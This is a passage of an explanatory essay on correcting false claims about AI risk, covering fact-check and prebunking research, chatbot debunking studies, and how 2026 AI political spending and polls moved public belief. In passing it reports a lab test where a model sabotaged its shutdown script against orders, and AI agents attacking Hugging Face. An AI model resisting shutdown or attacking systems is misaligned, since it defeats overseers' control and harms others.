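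**"No serious researcher believes this."** This claim is false. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a milder version of it in October 2023, when he wrote that very few academics believed in doomsday scenarios. He named four exceptions, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with him.

"Very few" is harder to judge. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 51% of respondents gave extinction or a similar disaster at least a 10% chance, but only a tenth of those invited responded. Even if every researcher who didn't respond would put the chance below 10%, about 5% of those invited put it at 10% or more. The true share is probably much higher. But a researcher who says 10% still thinks the disaster probably won't happen. LeCun may therefore be right that few researchers expect a catastrophe, though many think the risk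 is high enough to worry about.

| Claim | Fair correction |
|---|---|
| A chatbot uses a bottle of water per email | A typical text prompt probably uses about a millilitre or less, by the companies' own figures. These leave out training, and a data centre can still strain a local water supply. |
| An AI rewrote its own code to avoid shutdown | In a laboratory test, a model often sabotaged a script for shutting it down, and sometimes did so against explicit orders. |
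| Risk warnings are only marketing | AI companies can profit from warnings, so look for outside evidence. Many people who give the same warnings sell no AI. |
| No serious researcher believes this | Researchers disagree. About half of those who answered a 2024 survey gave a disaster at least a 10% chance, but most of those invited didn't answer. |

Each correction keeps the true part of the claim, because someone who hears only that the water figure was wrong may conclude that every complaint about data centres is invented.

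### What corrections achieve

Ordinary fact-checks change beliefs, but the change doesn't always last. *The Global Effectiveness of Fact-Checking* (Porter and Wood, 2021) tested them in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. On average, they reduced belief in false claims by 0.59 points on a five-point scale, and most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later. *The Ephemeral Effects of Fact-Checks on COVID-19 Misperceptions* (Carey et al., 2022) found that fact-checks reduced false beliefs about COVID-19 in the United States, Britain and Canada, but the improvement didn't last, even when people saw fact-checks repeatedly.

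Conspiracy theories are harder to correct. *The effectiveness of interventions addressing conspiracy beliefs*, a meta-analysis with 27,996 participants, found an average effect of 0.16 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, the average person who received an intervention would hold weaker conspiracy beliefs than only about 56% of people who received none. Some methods worked much better than others.

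For years, communicators also feared that corrections would backfire and strengthen the false belief. In one version of this theory, repeating a myth makes it more familiar, so people later remember it as true. Advisers therefore told journalists to avoid repeating false claims. Yet according to *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, the only clear demonstration was in an unpublished manuscript. Participants read a flyer of myths and facts about the flu vaccine, and half an hour later many remembered some of the myths as facts.

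A later experiment seemed to show that correcting vaccine myths could backfire, but *Correcting vaccine misinformation* (Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson, 2023) failed to replicate the result. Another version of the theory was that people hold their beliefs more strongly when a correction threatens their politics. Wood and Porter tested this on 52 political issues with more than 10,000 people and found no correction that had this effect.

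The early results may have come from poor measurement. Many studies used a single question, so a few careless answers could look like a stronger false belief. Participants may also have guessed what the researchers expected and answered accordingly. *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment* attributes both explanations to the psychologist Briony Swire-Thompson and her colleagues.

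Communicators can therefore repeat a false claim when they need to explain what is wrong with it. A more common problem is that people accept a correction but still rely on the false claim in later reasoning, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. Someone might accept that a story about an AI rewriting its own code is false but keep citing it as a reason to ban AI.

### Arguing with conspiracy believers

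Corrections may often fail because they don't address a person's actual reasons for believing something. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested this with 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory and their evidence for it, then discussed it with a chatbot for about eight minutes. A control group discussed an unrelated topic.

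On a 100-point scale, belief fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and 12.3 points more in the second. In follow-ups to the first experiment, the effect was just as large two months later. A professional fact-checker evaluated 128 of the chatbot's claims and rated 127 as true and one as misleading.

Most participants still leaned towards believing the conspiracy theory after discussing it with a chatbot; in the first experiment, only 27% of them fell below the midpoint of the belief scale. In Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories*, the psychologist Robbie Sutton argues that the psychological needs behind such beliefs remain, as hunger does after junk food.

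Some evidence suggests that the chatbot wasn't simply talking people out of everything. About 1% of participants, only a couple of dozen people, had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as the CIA's mind-control project MK Ultra, and their belief in it didn't fall. Participants also became less inclined to believe other conspiracy theories they hadn't discussed. This is an improvement if those theories are false, but a general habit of rejecting conspiracy theories would also lead people to reject the true story of the tobacco industry.

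In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) then removed one feature of the conversations at a time to find out why they work.

| What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.9 |
| The AI informed people instead of trying to persuade them | 11.6 |
| The AI gave answers half as long | 13.8 |
| People knew the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
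| The AI used no facts or reasoned arguments | 3.8 |

Only the last change made a clear difference, though the experiment could have missed differences of less than about six points. In a second experiment, a single message tailored to the person's reasons kept about 79% of the effect of a full conversation. Human communicators can do this without a chatbot by finding out why someone believes a claim and replying to those reasons. The results also suggest that people who want to correct a falsehood lose little by informing their audience instead of trying to persuade it.

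Facts are scarce just after a shocking event. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Compared with an unrelated chat, the conversations reduced participants' belief in their own conspiracy theories by about 7 points each time. A static list of known facts reduced belief by less. After the attack on Trump, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the chatbot relied more on explaining that unanswered questions are not evidence of a plot.

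That approach also works for the first reports of an AI incident. In July 2026, a careful writer could have said that nobody yet knew why OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and promised to update the story.

Corrections can also undo damage done by an AI. In experiments by Costello and colleagues, chatbots argued for conspiracy theories. Participants were then told that the AI had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19 points after the correction, to about 6 points below its starting level. However, these participants were corrected immediately, and people misled by a chatbot at home may never be.

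People may also become too dependent on AI help in judging claims. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), participants were 21 percentage points more accurate while an AI helped them judge news. By the fourth week, their accuracy without help, measured just after they had used the AI, had dropped by 15 points, mainly because they had become worse at recognising fake items.

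These experiments don't show that a chatbot could correct someone's estimate of the chance of extinction from AI. They tested beliefs in theories that are mostly false, so believing them less was usually an improvement. A chatbot could correct a false statement about an extinction survey or a test, but lowering someone's estimate of the risk would mean taking a side.

### Warning people in advance

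Inoculation, also called prebunking, warns people about a misleading technique before they encounter it. Like a vaccine, it exposes them to a weakened example, which is supposed to help them resist stronger ones later. In the online game *Bad News*, for example, players try to win followers by spreading misinformation and learn six techniques, including impersonating people, promoting conspiracy theories and discrediting opponents. More than a million people have played the game.

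In an early study of 196 people, *Good News about Bad News* (Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden, 2020) reported that players of the game Bad News became more confident and better at spotting misleading techniques in 18 fake headlines. Because all the headlines were fake, someone who had become suspicious of every headline would also have done well.

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed five earlier studies of *Bad News* and a similar game, using signal detection theory to separate discernment from response bias. When the true and fake items were comparable, players became more likely to call any item false but no better at telling true from fake.

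One Indian study of 1,002 people found a real improvement from the game *Bad News*. But it used different headlines before and after the game, so the later ones may just have been easier. In *Re-examining the bad news game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025) gave the same headlines to 150 Indian participants and swapped the order for about half. Neither discernment nor response bias changed significantly.

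The game's developers, Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024), acknowledged in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions* that such games might affect how people judge real news, and that the benefits fade without practice. They added exercises with feedback on whether players' answers were right. The exercises improved discernment, mainly by making players more accurate about real news, though the gains were small in some of the experiments.

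Sander van der Linden, one of the game's developers, also co-wrote a larger reply, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025). It reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people and concluded that games and videos improved discernment without making people more sceptical in general. But *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, which covered 30 experiments with 30,530 people, found that inoculation did not improve discernment and made people more inclined to call items false.

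The two analyses covered different sets of methods, which may explain part of the conflict. The choice of headlines also matters. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* shows that greater suspicion alone can look like an improvement if the false items start out looking true and the true items start out looking doubtful. Until researchers settle the dispute, a communicator shouldn't assume that a warning about misleading techniques won't reduce trust in accurate claims.

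It may help to remind people that a claim can use the persuasion techniques common in false claims, such as appeals to fear or authority, and still be true. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) taught people these techniques and gave some of them this reminder. In an experiment with 749 Americans, the lesson with the reminder didn't significantly improve discernment overall, but it improved discernment by 0.42 points on a seven-point scale for claims that people found unfamiliar. Belief in true claims stayed the same.

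People who got the lesson without the reminder didn't become more cynical either, but one language model in the study did. Its average rating of true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82 after it learned the techniques alone, and rose once Guo and colleagues added the reminder. A short warning about AI claims could follow the same pattern:

Some stories about AI present a laboratory test as a real-world event, and others dismiss a warning because of who gave it. Either kind of story may still be right about the danger, so it helps to check what happened and whether anyone independent has confirmed it.

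## Judging what campaigns and counter-campaigns did to public belief

Two political networks, one for stricter AI rules and one against, spent about $117 million between them on the American elections of November 2026. Other groups paid for advertisements, collected signatures from famous people or published books. Campaigners on both sides have claimed that their work changed public opinion or that their opponents' money backfired. Americans are more worried about AI than they were in 2021, but much of the increase came before most of these campaigns began.

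### Who paid for what

The campaign for stricter rules began with a signed statement on the risk of extinction from AI, organised in 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for an international halt to AI development. A month later the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that would surpass human thinking. Combs, in *'Protect what's human'*, lists Prince Harry, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the conservative activist Steve Bannon among the signatories. In early 2026 the institute spent $8 million on advertising under the slogan "Protect What's Human".

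The main counter-campaign is Leading the Future, which started in August 2025 and wants light national rules to replace differing state laws. It is a network of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited money on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that one affiliate supports Democrats, another supports Republicans, and a nonprofit called Build American AI can run policy advertisements without naming its donors.

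Money from the AI industry also supports stricter rules. Public First, a rival network (not connected to the London polling firm of the same name that Politico used), received $1 million from Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself gave millions to an associated nonprofit on the condition that none of it be spent on elections. Even with that condition, the gift may free other donors' money for campaigning.

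| Campaign | Intended audience | Money | What it tells people about catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, 2023 | Governments, press | Relied on signatures | Reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Governments, public | Relied on signatures | Extinction is one of several dangers |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, 2025 | General readers | Sold as a book | Superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone |
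| "Protect What's Human", 2026 | Parents, workers | $8 million | Nothing in the lines Combs quotes |
| Leading the Future | Voters, legislators | At least $54 million on the elections | Little; it stresses national rules and competition with China |
| Public First | Voters, legislators | Over $63 million on the elections | It backs candidates who want stricter rules |

Reports of Leading the Future's size differ because they count different things. The network said it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, while its main committee's official filing showed $50.3 million. Newsmax (2026), citing official filings, gives $75.5 million raised by 31 March 2026. The often repeated $140 million is money that donors had committed. The two election totals in the table come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* and suggest that the side asking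 for stricter rules spent slightly more. Someone who has heard only the $140 million figure will think the contest was far more lopsided.

AI companies also advertise themselves. OpenAI's first Super Bowl ad, in February 2025, presented ChatGPT as the latest in a line of great inventions starting with fire. The ad was meant to sell a product and create a mood, but it reached millions of people who had never read an argument about AI risk.

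### What the advertisements leave out

In one "Protect What's Human" advertisement, a narrator asks whether children will still have the friends, teachers and first dates that shaped earlier generations, and says that machines cannot raise children. Another praises the hands that built America. Viewers of these two advertisements would probably guess that the sponsor mainly wanted to protect families and workers. The sponsor, the Future of Life Institute, has the larger aim of steering technology away from "extreme large-scale risks", and it had asked for a ban on superintelligence a few months before the advertisements.

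Leading the Future's advertisements can be even further from its aims. In New York it opposed Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had written the state's AI safety law, by attacking his past work for Palantir, a data company that supplies immigration enforcement. Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale is one of the network's donors. When the network discusses AI policy, it argues that a patchwork of state laws would help China win the AI race. That may be a reason to accept some risk, but it is not evidence that the risk is small.

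A viewer could watch all of these advertisements without learning whether AI agents have ever escaped their restrictions, or how much researchers disagree about the risk of extinction. If her estimate of the chance of catastrophe changed, she would be reacting to the tone or to her opinion of the people speaking. The advertisements could in principle inform her about nearer-term dangers, but the lines Combs quotes are mostly questions and appeals, which can't be true or false.

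The 2023 statement and the book both address extinction. The statement gives no probability, so people who disagreed widely about how likely extinction is could sign it. The book makes a much stronger claim, but only about what would happen if someone built the kind of AI it warns about. A reader could accept its whole argument and still think extinction unlikely because she expects governments to stop anyone from building it.

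### What the elections showed

NDTV Profit reports that 10 of the 17 candidates backed by Public First (59%) won seats in Congress. Leading the Future's candidates won 41 of 48 (85%), with two races still undecided. Brad Carson, a co-founder of Public First, nevertheless called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Leading the Future also claimed successes.

A super PAC can get a high success rate by backing candidates who would have won anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that Leading the Future imitated. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also put much of its money into safe seats. A group that backs 40 certain winners and 8 candidates with even chances should expect 44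 wins out of 48, even if its money has no effect.

Bores's defeat is the network's best-known success, but the spending doesn't show that industry money decided the race. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Bores, and he lost even though Public First spent nearly twice as much, $15 million, supporting him.

The AI super PACs' largest failure was in South Carolina, where the Republican senator Darline Graham lost in a state that Donald Trump had carried by 18 points. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, describes the race as the industry's main bet of the autumn. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, put the spending for Graham at $4.8 million (NDTV Profit gives $4.1 million). They interpret the wider result as a rejection of Silicon Valley's donors, but they also describe a national swing that carried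 Democrats to victory in Texas. Without any AI money, Graham might still have lost, possibly by more.

Helping a candidate win doesn't secure their support on AI policy either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now governor-elect of Florida, who then endorsed state AI rules that its funders oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the candidates it helped most, wants "federal guardrails".

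*So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, from Daily Caller News Foundation, reports that two-thirds of voters in exit polls expected AI to do society more harm than good, and that 56% called AI and data centres "crucial" or a "major factor" in their choice. But HR NEWS notes that AI ranked low when pollsters asked voters which issues would decide their vote. Many candidates campaigned against data centres, which people associate with higher electricity bills, and voters can oppose a data centre near their town without having an opinion about whether AI could destroy humanity.

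### Have people become more worried?

Polls can show a change in opinion only if they belong to a series that repeats the same question, and few of the polls that made headlines in 2026 do.

| Question and group | Earlier reading | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|
| Pew: more concerned than excited about AI, all adults | 37% (2021) | 52% (June 2026) |
| Pew: the same, adults under 30 | 31% (2021) | 55% (June 2026) |
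| Pew: AI will mean fewer jobs within 20 years | 64% (2024) | 71% (June 2026) |
| YouGov: concerned that AI could end humanity, liberals | 42% (2023) | 61% (September 2026) |
| YouGov: the same, conservatives | 45% (2023) | 44% (September 2026) |
| AP-NORC: AI is developing too fast | None | 64% (September 2026) |

The Pew series is the longest. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that among people aged 30 and over, the rise came mainly in the first two years. The figure for all adults was 52% in both the summer of 2023 and June 2026. By the summer of 2023 the public had seen ChatGPT and the extinction statement, but the book, the advertisements and both political networks came later. Their combined effect on this measure among all adults is too small to see.

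Young adults are the exception. *Young Americans increasingly wary of AI* (Beril, 2026) reports their figure as 39% in 2024, and Tynes, in *Pew*, reports 47% in 2025. The figure has risen steadily by eight points a year, without speeding up after any one campaign. The share who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose over the same period.

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, notes that Pew's 2021 question referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" and included a short definition, which later versions dropped. That may have slightly affected the first reading. In all five 2026 surveys that Roser compared, negative views outnumbered positive ones, whatever the wording. But this isn't evidence of a trend. In Gallup's survey with Bentley University, the share saying that AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31%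 in 2024.

Comparing different polls can suggest a trend that never happened. In April 2026, a Politico poll found that 44% of Americans thought AI was developing too quickly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that AP-NORC's figure in late September was 64%. Much of the 20-point gap probably comes from the questions and samples, not from alarm at the summer's incidents. AP-NORC draws its panel at random, while Politico surveyed people online. Majorities had also said that AI was advancing too quickly as early as February, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026).

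YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* has the most relevant polling series because it covers extinction. Liberals became much more concerned between 2023 and 2026, and conservatives didn't. If both groups had learned of the same events and weighed them the same way, both would probably have become more concerned. They may instead have followed politicians they trust, since President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax". Liberals may also distrust AI companies more now that several of their leaders give money to Republicans. Or the mix of people who call themselves liberal may have changed.

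### Why timing cannot identify the cause

Pew's latest survey ended on 28 June 2026, about two weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so it can't show how the public reacted to the summer's incidents. The polls from late September can't separate the effect of the incidents from that of other influences. By then Americans had also heard Amodei call for slower development and other company heads agree with him, and had seen months of campaigning and rows over data centres. The share of adults using chatbots had risen from 33% to 49% in two years, so many people could also judge from their own experience.

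These causes influence one another. Company heads called for a slowdown partly because of what their systems had done that summer. Campaigns also respond to opinion as well as shaping it. Sledge reports that the AI super PACs cut their spending on congressional races as public anger grew, and only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. So the fact that worry rose as spending fell doesn't mean that the cuts made people more worried.

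Asking the same question every week would help to separate the effect of July's news from that of September's. Isolating a campaign's effect also requires a comparison group. Suppose pollsters had asked about catastrophic risk in Bores's district and in similar districts nearby, before and after the primary. If the share seeing a high risk had risen from 30% to 42% in his district and from 30% to 40% in the others, national news would probably explain about 10 of the 12 points, and the local campaign about 2. The same comparison could work for "Protect What's Human" if the institute chose at random which cities to advertise in.

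### How much can advertising do?

Research on political advertising suggests modest effects. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments in 2018, and their best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising have zero effect on how Americans vote in general elections. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck (2020) showed advertisements from the 2016 presidential race to 34,000 people in 59 experiments. On average, an advertisement changed how people intended to vote by 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

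Advertisements can have larger effects for a short time. In 2006, Alan Gerber and colleagues got a campaign for governor of Texas to launch about $2 million of broadcast advertising at random times in different media markets. Daily interviews showed that the ads strongly affected voters' preferences, but the effects soon faded.

The $8 million behind "Protect What's Human" comes to about 3 cents per American adult. If a thousand views cost $25, an assumed but plausible price, the money would buy 320 million views, or slightly more than one per adult. A national survey would have little chance of detecting the effect of seeing a sixty-second advertisement once. The two networks spent $21.3 million on Bores's race alone, about $28 for every resident of a typical district. Local effects are therefore more plausible, although that money paid for messages about a candidate.

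These experiments may underestimate how much advertising can change beliefs about AI, because most Americans already have a party but few have a settled view of AI catastrophe. In earlier experiments, a single text or news item about AI changed readers' ratings by 7 to 29 points, but those readers were paid to read to the end and were questioned straight away. Someone half-watching an advertisement during a football game should change their mind much less, so I would expect the true effect of a national campaign this size to be a point or two at most, mainly among people who had thought little about AI.

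Opposing messages may reduce that further. In experiments published in 2007, the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman gave people arguments for and against proposals such as a plan to limit urban sprawl. A strong argument heard alone changed people's opinions. When people heard strong arguments from both sides, the effects largely cancelled out and their opinions stayed closer to their own values. Repeating a weak argument had little effect, and a weak argument heard alongside a strong opposing one could even push people away from the position it supported. In later experiments, they presented the two sides weeks apart, and the more recent message usually had more influence.

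Campaigns that cancel each other out don't make anyone better informed, though. Chong and Druckman called an argument strong if people found it compelling, whether or not it was accurate. The AI campaigns also barely compete on catastrophic risk, since one side talks about children and the other about China. A viewer who hears both may keep her old opinion of regulation and learn nothing about catastrophic risk.

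### How news multiplies a risk

News coverage probably reached far more people than the advertisements did. In 1988 Roger Kasperson, Ortwin Renn, Paul Slovic and colleagues proposed a framework called the social amplification of risk, in which news outlets, officials and campaigners can make a danger seem larger or smaller as they pass on information about it. The public's reaction then leads to effects such as new laws or lost sales, which produce more news. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 caused no immediate deaths, but it led to stricter rules and greater opposition to nuclear power around the world.

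Something similar happened in 2026, when AI agents attacked a company, investigators published reports, company heads called for a slowdown, and pollsters asked whether AI could destroy humanity. Newspapers reported the answers, and candidates repeated the warnings. In his victory speech, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia spoke of tech titans who build bunkers while warning of extinction.

This kind of repetition can distort belief even if each report is accurate. In the earlier example, news of the break-in at Hugging Face raised a listener's credence in a catastrophe from 2% to about 4%. If she then hears about the break-in from an investigator, a company head, a pollster and a senator, and treats each report as new evidence as strong as the first, she doubles her odds five times in all and reaches about 40%. Most of that increase is a mistake, because all five reports trace back to one event.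 Separate break-ins by other companies' systems would deserve some extra weight, though less than fully independent evidence would.

If people had paid too little attention to what AI agents can do, amplification through wide coverage may have brought their beliefs closer to the evidence. The framework describes the events of 2026 well, but it doesn't predict which dangers will spread or how far, so it doesn't show how much of the worry was excessive.

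### Did the industry's money backfire?

*AI Billionaires Are Flooding Money Into Politics to Influence Elections* (Landymore, 2026) claimed in October that the spending was backfiring. The main evidence was a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. About three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate who took money from AI super PACs, Common Dreams reports, and about 85% were concerned about AI companies spending to influence the elections.

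The pollster Data for Progress ran the survey with Guardrails Action, which campaigns for strong AI regulation. Guardrails Action belongs to the Guardrails Alliance, which itself spends money on elections to oppose the AI industry. The results may still be accurate, but the sponsor and its allies gain if candidates come to fear AI money. The question was also hypothetical and told people about the money first, and few voters want to say they approve of corporate influence.

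Real voters may not know who funds a candidate. In Politico's April poll, 9% of Americans had heard of Leading the Future, compared with 48% for the National Rifle Association. If three-quarters of that 9% would punish a candidate for having the group's support, that would be less than 7% of voters. The figure was probably higher in November, because opponents had made the money an issue by then and voters can dislike "AI money" without knowing any group's name.

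The election results can't confirm the claim either. White finds that in competitive races, most of the cryptocurrency and AI money went to losing candidates. But super PACs spend heavily where their candidate is in trouble, and in a year of Democratic gains many of those candidates were Republicans. The spending would therefore have correlated with losing even if it had helped. A fair test would compare similar candidates of the same party, with and without AI money, or show voters an advertisement and tell a random half of them who paid for it.

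The evidence of a backlash is better among the industry's own people. After the Bores race, many OpenAI employees objected to the spending, and Brockman withdrew a planned gift of $25 million. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the super PAC had named, also distanced himself from it. Bores says the money "really served to elevate the issue of AI". He is not a neutral judge, but attacking a safety law's author plausibly brought the law more attention. None of this shows that the spending made people think AI is more dangerous.

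Other polls about AI and the elections also came from firms or groups with a stake in politics. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, describes a survey by the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette in which 58% of voters opposed building superintelligent AI. Pew, AP-NORC and Quinnipiac, which have no public affairs clients, also find widespread concern. Advocates' polls therefore aren't needed to show that people distrust AI, but the backfire claim does need evidence that the industry's spending increased that distrust, and the Guardrails Action poll did not test this.

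### Did beliefs become more accurate?

No published study shows that the campaigns on either side made the public's beliefs about AI risk more accurate. The repeated polls measure how people feel or what they expect. None of the series above includes the same factual questions about AI every year, or questions about how much experts disagree.

The public may have moved further from expert opinion on jobs. In Pew's 2024 surveys, 64% of the public and 39% of AI experts expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over twenty years. By 2026, 71% of the public expected this. If experts' views hadn't changed, the gap would have grown from 25 points to 32. But AI improved a great deal in those two years and experts may have changed their minds too, so the public could have been right to change its view.

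For extinction, the polls can't even show the direction of any error. A liberal who became "concerned" between 2023 and 2026 may have raised their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 2%, or from 10% to 40%, and the midpoint rule can produce different results for the two changes.

One poll suggests that Americans distinguish between dangers. In October 2026, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% saw a high risk of many jobs disappearing, and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. This order is sensible, since hacking by AI has already happened. But the poll measured opinion only once, and people may have ranked these dangers the same way before any of the campaigns began.
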